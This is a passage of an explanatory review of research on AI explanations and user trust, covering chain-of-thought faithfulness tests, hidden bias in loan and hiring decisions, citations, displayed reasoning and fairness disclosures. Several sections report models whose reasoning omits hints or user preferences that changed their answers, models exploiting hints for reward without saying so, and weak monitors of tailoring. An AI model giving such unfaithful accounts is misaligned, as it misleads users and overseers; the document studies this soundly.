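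Some deception can't be detected from decisions and explanations alone. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match. Someone who doesn't know what a cat is can't discover the error. But Schneider and colleagues also prove that a factor missing from the explanations can be detected if two inputs differ only in that factor and lead to different decisions. To expose the lender, an investigator needs two applicants with the same income and history, one from each side of town. The investigator can do this without seeing inside the model but must see both decisions, while an ordinary applicant sees only one.

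### When the explanation is more generated text

The bail explanations were separate rules that researchers had fitted to a model's decisions. A chatbot writes its own explanation piece by piece, the same way it writes its answer. It often writes out steps before answering, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this helps the models solve hard problems.

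A language model generates each piece of text from everything written so far, so text that comes before an answer can affect it. A chain of thought, which is written before the answer, is therefore more likely to show the real reasons than an explanation added afterwards, but it may not include everything that affected the answer. Many researchers have still treated chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

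Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input, much like the investigator with two loan applicants:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

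If the hint changes 100 answers and 40 of the explanations mention it, the faithfulness rate is 40%. Questions where the model keeps its original answer don't count, because the hint may not have influenced that answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that language models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, a team at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Claude mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. This is a problem for readers because Steyvers and colleagues found that they have more confidence in longer explanations.

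Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Across 498 questions, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the hint, but it was not strongly related to model size.

| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
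| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. This doesn't show that the model had become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for counting a hint as acknowledged, and the company serving the model may have updated it. In Young's own results, a newer DeepSeek model reached 89.9% on the same questions, which is better evidence of progress.

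The figures also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young mainly used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale words and used language models only if it found none, put the overall rate at 82.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for the first. The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but often didn't make clear that the professor's view had determined the answer. Someone who reads "A professor believes it's B, but let me work it out", followed by an argument for B, will think the argument determined the answer.

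Many users also won't see most of these acknowledgements, because they appear only in the reasoning text and not in the final answer. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Influences that nobody planted

Exam questions with planted hints are artificial. In ordinary use, an assistant may learn about a user from a profile, old emails or browsing history, then adjust its answer to suit that user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 downloadable models. One question was about how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received information about the user's politics. This information came either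 in the user's message or from a tool, as it would if the assistant had searched the user's email. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as messages, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, when the answer did follow the user's preference. For all 15 models, the rate was lower when the information came from a tool than when it was in the message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. It was also lower for every model when the preference had to be inferred. To see how often users would get a tailored answer with no record of the tailoring, the researchers calculated:

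unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers are tailored without any record. In the experiment, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring increased when the information was in the user's message.

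A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest faithfulness rate in Young's test of planted hints. In Gema and colleagues' test, it often followed the user's preference but seldom recorded deciding to do so. A buyer who chose it for its faithfulness on exam questions could be wrong about how it would handle personal information.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a case much like the imaginary lender. They had seven language models decide on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one fact. A single pair of differing decisions could be due to chance, so they counted how often such pairs favoured each version. If the fact had no influence, the two counts should be about equal.

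When researchers changed only a sentence about applicants' religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 approved those from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion as a factor in just 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the contradiction.

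Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task without citing gender as a reason, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. The effects were usually a few percentage points, so most decisions probably depended mainly on the finances that the explanations cited. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, fair or unfair. They acknowledge that the software that rewrote the applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended fact, although they discarded 42% of the candidate factors after checking for this.

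Larger effects have appeared in hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender when the task included realistic details about the employer. Models also inferred candidates' backgrounds from clues such as their colleges, and the resulting bias did not show in the models' reasoning.

Medical explanations can have the same fault. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each fact in a question affected a model's answers with how often the explanations mentioned it. In one medical example, the patient's living conditions and medical history influenced Claude's answers most, but the explanations often omitted both. They always mentioned the physical examination findings, which had little effect. A doctor reading these explanations would have seen a conventional clinical argument and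 checked the examination findings instead of the facts that most influenced the answers.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

These tests count an important omission as unfaithfulness, but every explanation leaves something out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A language model performs a vast number of operations simultaneously, and a few sentences can describe only part of that computation.

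Researchers took explanations that had failed the hint test and tried other tests on them. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, and another made the model unlearn a single reasoning step. If the answer changed, the reasoning had some influence on it. In some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question. If models left out the hint because of limited space or chance, some explanations should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

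The objection shows that a missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation worthless. But the objection is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because they normally see one explanation, not 16. Passing another test shows that the stated reasoning mattered, but does not rule out other influences. If a loan applicant's religion affected the decision, an explanation that correctly described their debts but left out their religion would mislead them.

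The required standard also depends on the purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that people can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but that it may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR prefers to see it as a scratchpad for working out difficult problems rather than an account of the model's reasons. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that such monitoring is limited when a user's preference influences the answer. They had another language model look for tailored answers, and it achieved an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved its score by at most 0.02.

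### Effects of training and deliberate deception

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, but a language model can give an unfaithful explanation without any such plan. Developers commonly reward models for correct answers or for responses that people prefer. Neither reward requires an accurate account of what produced the answer, and people may prefer a tidy argument to an admission that the model went along with the professor. According to Young, the Anthropic team found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

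Young suggests that training also explains why models mention some hints less often than others. They may not mention a professor's hint because deferring to a professor conflicts with training to reason independently, but may mention a stolen answer key because it resembles the misconduct that developers train them to point out. This explanation fits the results, but Young did not test it by training models differently.

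The gap between reasoning and final answers is harder to interpret. Young describes the models as suppressing what they had recognised, and compares them to models that behave differently when monitored. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. A keyword count is also more likely to find a match in a longer text. Gema and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding anything from a monitor. When they told models that a system would review their reasoning, the gap between messages and tools changed by at most 7 percentage points, and the direction varied by model. They tried only one wording of this notice.

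Arcuschin and colleagues point out that unmentioned influences undermine oversight whether or not anyone concealed them on purpose, and the user ends up with the same false belief. The cause does affect who is to blame and what would help. A developer can try to correct a side effect of training, but a company that wants to mislead its customers has no reason to correct the explanations. Schneider and colleagues accept that, in borderline cases, one person might call an explanation deceptive and another might call it simplified.

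The lender made an honest mistake if it fitted the income rule in good faith and took 95% fidelity as proof that the rule explained the system's decisions. The same explanation would become deceptive if the lender later compared matched applicants, found that the decisions depended entirely on neighbourhood, and still told people that their incomes were too low.

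## The reasoning and sources that chatbots display

A chatbot user usually has more to go on than a rejected loan applicant, who may have only the lender's word. Someone who asks about chest pain might see a panel of reasoning steps, links to medical websites and a note that the chatbot searched the web. Unlike a stated accuracy or a confident tone, these displays seem to offer a way to check that particular answer. But they can also reassure people who never check anything.

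### What a check requires

The reasoning a chatbot displays often differs from the text the model wrote while working. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek's R1 gives access to the full text. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out the step where the model went wrong.

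Reasoning can help a reader check an answer even if it isn't faithful. If every step of a calculation is right, so is the result, whatever produced it. But this works only if no step is missing and the reader can judge each one. Without medical knowledge or a source, Eric can't judge a step such as "pain that gets worse with movement is unlikely to come from the heart".

A link helps a user only if it opens, the page supports the chatbot's claim, and the page itself is right. The user can see at once that a link is broken, but has to read the page to discover that it doesn't support the claim. A note listing the chatbot's searches lets the user check less. If someone asks about chest pain and the note lists only searches about muscle strain, they can see that the chatbot never looked up heart trouble, but not whether its answer follows from the pages it found. The note also has to be a record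 kept by the software that ran the searches, because a model can write a plausible list of searches that were never run.

### How often people check

Survey estimates of how often people check chatbots' answers vary widely. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, only 8.5% of participants said they rarely verified answers. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security company's survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. The questions differed, and people may also mean different things by checking. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), where people used both web search and a chatbot, participants most often verified an answer by judging it subjectively rather than comparing it with other sources. One participant considered a question settled because the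 chatbot's answer sounded logical.

Some users judge whether to trust a chatbot by how well it follows their instructions. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts made them with ChatGPT, and several took its ability to do what they asked as evidence that they could trust it. Yet ChatGPT recognised a problem in only 8 of the participants' 32 flawed or ambiguous requests. A chatbot that carries out a flawed request exactly as asked will look trustworthy to users who judge it this way.

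Recording clicks is a better way to measure whether people check sources than asking them to remember. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded whether 308 people in the United States opened the links under a chatbot's answers. Each person saw four answers with links. 189 people never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for all four answers. People opened a link for about 26% of the answers that had them. People who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't. Their pay didn't depend on how many questions they got right, so they had little reason to spend the extra minute.

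### Explanations, links and contradictions

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted the wrong answer in 9 of those 13. When they still reached the right answer, they had usually checked a source. The researchers also noticed that participants became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

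They then tested these observations on the 308 people, using prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta got half of the questions wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web. The last column of the table averages the results across right and wrong advice.

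| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether its answers were right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers, though not statistically significantly, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction.

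Even with links, people did little better than chance. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a separate group could answer, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. That is why people with no explanation or links agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot use, but comparing the rows is still informative.

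When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to do so. The pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, yet most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer. People who saw links but didn't open them also did slightly better than people who saw none (19.5%), so reading the pages may not explain the whole benefit.

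Links also made people more confident in their final answers. On questions that Theta got wrong, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when there were links but no explanation. Some participants took missing links as a sign that the answer was wrong, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for this reason. This rule could not help them in the experiment, because Theta's right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links.

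People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

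Readers can notice that 213 is about half of 430 without clicking anything or knowing the subject, but seven in ten still accepted the answers. The contradictions occurred by chance in three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. If the contradictions caused it, polishing a chatbot's explanations without making its answers more accurate could do harm by removing one of the few warnings users can recognise.

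### When the links are bad

The links in Theta's answers led to good pages. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links that don't lead to good pages affect trust. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults responses from Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results. The nine topics included gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each response was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of trust.

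Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text significantly less if they believed that AI had produced it. Adding links increased their trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so at least as much as valid ones. The increase was largest among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. It was significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. There was no significant increase for vaccines or health care, so the result may not extend to Eric's question.

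This result is compatible with the finding that links help people reject wrong answers, because the two studies measured different things. Theta's questions had definite answers that people could check on a good page, and the researchers counted how often people got them right. Li and Aral measured trust in responses about broad public issues. The text was the same whether or not the links worked, so a broken link did not make a response false. Their experiment shows that people trusted responses with bad links as much as those with good ones, but not that bad links led them to believe more falsehoods.

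Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, with different kinds of supporting information. Passages from the sources increased trust most, but only on factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored them on subjective ones. Participants did not always trust the better answer more.

Clicks on citations are also hard to interpret. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* treats checking a citation as the opposite of trusting an answer, because someone who trusts the answer has less reason to check. But in Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in the AI clicked more and spent less time on the results. Many of those clicks probably came from people who wanted to read more and did not doubt the answer.

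How much harm links do depends on how often they fail to support the answer. An audit needs to measure both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes ten claims and cites sources for eight of them, and six of those citations support the claim, then 75% of the citations are sound but only 60% of the claims are supported. A chatbot could score perfectly on the first measure by correctly citing a source for one obvious fact and leaving every other claim uncited.

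According to Kim and colleagues, a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that answers from popular AI search engines often contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. When Kim and colleagues collected links from the AI search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024, every page was real and relevant to the question, although they could not check every statement on the pages. Newer systems have since replaced those tested in both studies. In either study, some citations could have led to a real, relevant page that didn't support the sentence citing it, which is the fault users are least likely to notice.

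### Reasoning shown or hidden

Displayed reasoning might help users see when a system has overlooked something. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

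For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw one line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion.

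| | Reasoning hidden | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants sensibly followed the AI less when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning cut back less. The reasoning could not have helped them weigh personality fit, because the AI had no information about it. Eric would be in the same position if he had never told the app that his father had a heart attack at 45. A careful argument from the app about his symptoms might make him less likely to act on that family history.

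The effect was about four percentage points, and the bottom row of the table may exaggerate the damage. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, which left them less room to improve. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident.

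Palod and colleagues looked for effects on right and wrong answers separately. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek's R1 had answered half the problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether its answer was right.

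| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It helped people recognise good answers but not catch bad ones, a milder result than the paper's conclusion that full reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers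 by 7 points, but with 25 people in each group and about 100 judgements behind each figure, that drop could easily be chance.

Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument after R1 had already answered. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Confusing reasoning seems to have worked as a warning, much like Theta's contradictions.

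Simply seeing a chatbot display its thinking can also reassure people. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants interpreted a chatbot's visible thinking as effort on their behalf. One wrote that "it was really processing before responding which gave me confidence".

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared standard reasoning with a version written for ordinary readers. The 37 people who saw the reader-friendly version found it easier to use and more useful than the 43 who saw the standard one did. But they were not significantly better at judging answers or correcting mistakes, and they did not trust the system significantly more.

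A way of presenting reasoning can improve performance while lowering satisfaction, or the reverse. *Graphionale* (2026) compared reasoning in ordinary text with reasoning drawn as a graph. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced misplaced trust and helped people correct errors, but people found them less satisfying and harder to use. On visual puzzles, people found the graphs more satisfying and more helpful, but the graphs made their trust less accurate.

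Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation, and 5.70 with another.

### Which mistakes readers notice

Readers find some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral judgement each. A model had reasoned from a picture and a short description of a situation to decide whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of flaw into the rest. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

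| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking back at the picture, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission. Every sentence in a chatbot's reasoning about chest pain may be true even if the reasoning never mentions the heart. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

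These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers explicitly asked about errors. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no detectable effect on trust. People who trusted the system more were also less likely to report an error. This correlation doesn't show that trust made them careless, since noticing an error is a reason to trust the system less.

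A reader can be right to accept a chatbot's answer even when its reasoning is flawed. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked a chatbot's answers to factual questions. They accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. In the paper's example, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning puts the city in California. Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept that answer and ignore the reasoning. Sun and colleagues also found no significant difference between reasoning that appeared immediately, after a delay or only when the user clicked a button.

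Changing the layout had a larger effect when it made individual steps easier to inspect. Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how well 125 people found errors in solutions to mathematical problems. They found 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step text, 80.6% in interactive text and 85.6% in an interactive graph. This fits the argument that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. The result may not carry over to Eric's question, where the difficulty is a lack of medical knowledge rather than the layout of the steps.

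### How lay users test a chatbot

People can look for what a chatbot gets wrong in general, rather than checking single answers. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 non-specialists in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. The participants held 551 conversations and flagged any problems they found. They mostly asked about things related to their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they expected.

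Participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that users see the chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, although it is probabilistic, and that they judge the chatbot by surface cues, especially its performance and usefulness.

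*Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the project, calls such cues "trust anchors". Its examples are a professional tone, fast responses and the mere presence of citations, none of which depends on whether the answer is right. The article adds that people tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still treat people unfairly in ways that no single conversation reveals.

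It is reasonable to trust a chatbot somewhat more after looking for faults and finding none, but participants had only about two conversations each. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations, someone who has two will miss it about 90% of the time, and would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A user who expected several faults and found only one can also reasonably trust the chatbot more. Otherwise, a user who has just seen the chatbot fail has more reason to check its next answer.

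## Displays of honesty and fairness, and the cost of candour

A few conversations rarely expose a system's faults, so users depend partly on what its makers choose to reveal. HealthChecker could warn Eric that it is unsure about chest pain, or that most of its training data came from women. He might use the warning to decide when to see a doctor, but he might also take it as a sign that the app is honest and trust it more in general. Honesty and fairness belong to integrity, one of the three characteristics of a trustworthy party in the model of Mayer and colleagues, but a system's makers can easily write that it is honest whether or not that is true.

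### Integrity in a calorie task

Mehrotra and Centeio Jorge tested such displays with 160 people, who estimated the calories in 15 dishes from around the world with the help of an AI agent. In each round, participants looked at a photograph and picked one of four answers. They then saw the agent's answer and explanation, ticked a box if they thought the agent could estimate better than they could, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, and the top three scorers qualified for a €15 voucher. After learning the correct answer, participants could adjust a "trust meter", which ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

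The agent was right in 11 of the 15 rounds for everyone. Each of the four groups saw a different kind of explanation:

- Baseline explanations gave the source of the data, the estimated total and the agent's answer.
- Honesty explanations began with a statement that honesty is important. They then admitted doubt about part of the dish, gave a reason such as too little training data, and explained what the confidence figure meant.
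- Transparency explanations described how the agent had reached its answer, for instance by finding a similar dish in its training data, and included a display of how well the ingredients matched.
- Fairness explanations warned about possible bias. In one example, the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry all came from Western populations, and none was listed as a chef.

The researchers also wrote a formal definition of appropriate trust for tasks in which a person has to choose between their own answer and an AI's. Let T be the person's trust in the agent for the task, B their belief about their own trustworthiness at it, and TW the actual trustworthiness of each. Trust is appropriate in either of two cases:

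- T > B, TW(agent) ≥ TW(person), and the person selects the agent
- T < B, TW(person) ≥ TW(agent), and the person selects their own answer

For trust to be appropriate, the person's belief, their choice and the facts all have to agree. In the experiment, the person or agent whose answer was closer to the truth counted as more trustworthy in that round. People over-trust the agent if they believe it is more trustworthy and choose its answer when their own is better, and under-trust it in the reverse case. Mehrotra and Centeio Jorge use "inconsistency" for cases where people act against their own beliefs, like a driver who trusts an automatic gearbox but changes gear by hand for pleasure. The outcome is good if the person's choice is at least as good as the alternative, and bad otherwise.

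| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Over-trust | Under-trust | Inconsistent, good outcome | Inconsistent, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 5.0% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 7.8% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 6.5% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 6.8% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 6.0% |

Only the fairness explanations significantly increased appropriate trust. They did so by making people trust the agent more, even though the explanations warned about its weaknesses. One participant reasoned that an assistant that admits its data are biased is "more trustworthy than my common sense". Under-trust fell and over-trust rose, although neither change was statistically significant.

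People's choices improved much less than appropriate trust did. They submitted the better answer, or one as good (appropriate trust plus inconsistency with a good outcome), in 74.5% of rounds with baseline explanations and 77.0% with fairness explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the 13-point rise in appropriate trust therefore reflects a closer match between what people said they believed and what they did. Some of the mismatch may come from the tick box, because anyone who didn't bother to tick it counted as believing in their own answer.

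This definition, like rates of overreliance, can count a sensible choice as a mistake because it turned out badly. Some participants were also inconsistent as a strategy. One reported that they had tried saying they trusted the agent and then not following it, and planned to do so again if it kept their score up.

The honesty explanations did not significantly increase appropriate trust, but they raised readings on the trust meter. In the study's statistical model, trust was 7.8 points higher than with baseline explanations after a round in which the agent was wrong, but only about 3.2 points higher after one in which it was right. A wrong answer after a right one lowered the meter by about 15 points on average, and two wrong answers in a row lowered it by about 35. *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2023), which gives preliminary results, reports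 that the advantage of the honesty explanations was greater after two consecutive errors.

The agent was equally accurate in every group, so better performance can't explain the extra trust. One participant who saw honesty explanations wrote that the agent mostly talked about being honest, and added, "I think it is, so I trust it". Honesty explanations scored highest on the trust meter, but fairness explanations did best on appropriate trust. Neither kind clearly led to better choices, and people who saw honesty explanations submitted the better answer in 71.8% of rounds, slightly less often than the baseline group.

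The experiment can't separate the effect of the declarations of principle from that of the information that followed them. The fairness explanations named particular gaps in the data, which may have been more useful than the opening statement about bias. All three kinds of explanation were also more than twice as long as the baseline. The transparency explanations may have failed because of their design, since participants found the matching display hard to follow. One called it "simply too much of information for me". The groups gave similar ratings for how helpful the explanations were and how comfortable they felt with their decisions.

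### Whether people notice unfair decisions

Bias in the data on curries harms nobody, but the same fault in a lender's model can lead to people being refused loans. People's trust in a decision process is also closely related to how fair it seems. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), a pilot with 58 people, found a correlation of 0.78 between ratings of the process's fairness and the decision-maker's trustworthiness, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who knew more about AI rated the system as both fairer and more trustworthy. An explanation that only makes decisions seem fair could therefore gain trust that the system doesn't deserve, and knowing about AI may not protect people from this.

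*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice and correct a bias. The researchers asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The applications came from a real lending website, but the researchers made up each applicant's gender or college. They then trained two models on data in which women repaid on time less often than men. One model used the applicant's gender. The other used the applicant's college, and because some were women's colleges, it could discriminate against women without being given their gender.

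The researchers measured fairness by parity:

parity = share of women approved ÷ share of men approved

In each set of ten applicants, the model approved two of the five women and three of the five men, so its parity was 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Participants could improve on the model's parity by overruling some of its decisions.

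Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw a chart showing how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. After ten applicants, everyone learned that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of those who saw the applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. They then judged ten more applicants.

| What participants saw | Model used gender | Model used colleges |
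|---|---|---|
| Chart | Rated the model less fair, but parity fell | No change in perceived fairness, and parity fell |
| Disclosure without a chart | No significant change | Rated the model less fair if they learned about the colleges, but parity did not change |
| Disclosure with a chart | Approved more women, but parity did not rise significantly | Rated the model less fair, and parity rose |

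The charts helped people notice bias when the word "gender" appeared in them, but not when the model used college as a proxy for gender. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than those who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's decisions instead of challenging them. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the model's predictions and explanations were no longer shown.

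The charts also made people's decisions more accurate, because women in these data repaid on time less often than men. Following the biased model could therefore make someone's decisions more accurate but less fair, and a lender that measured only accuracy would have considered the charts a success.

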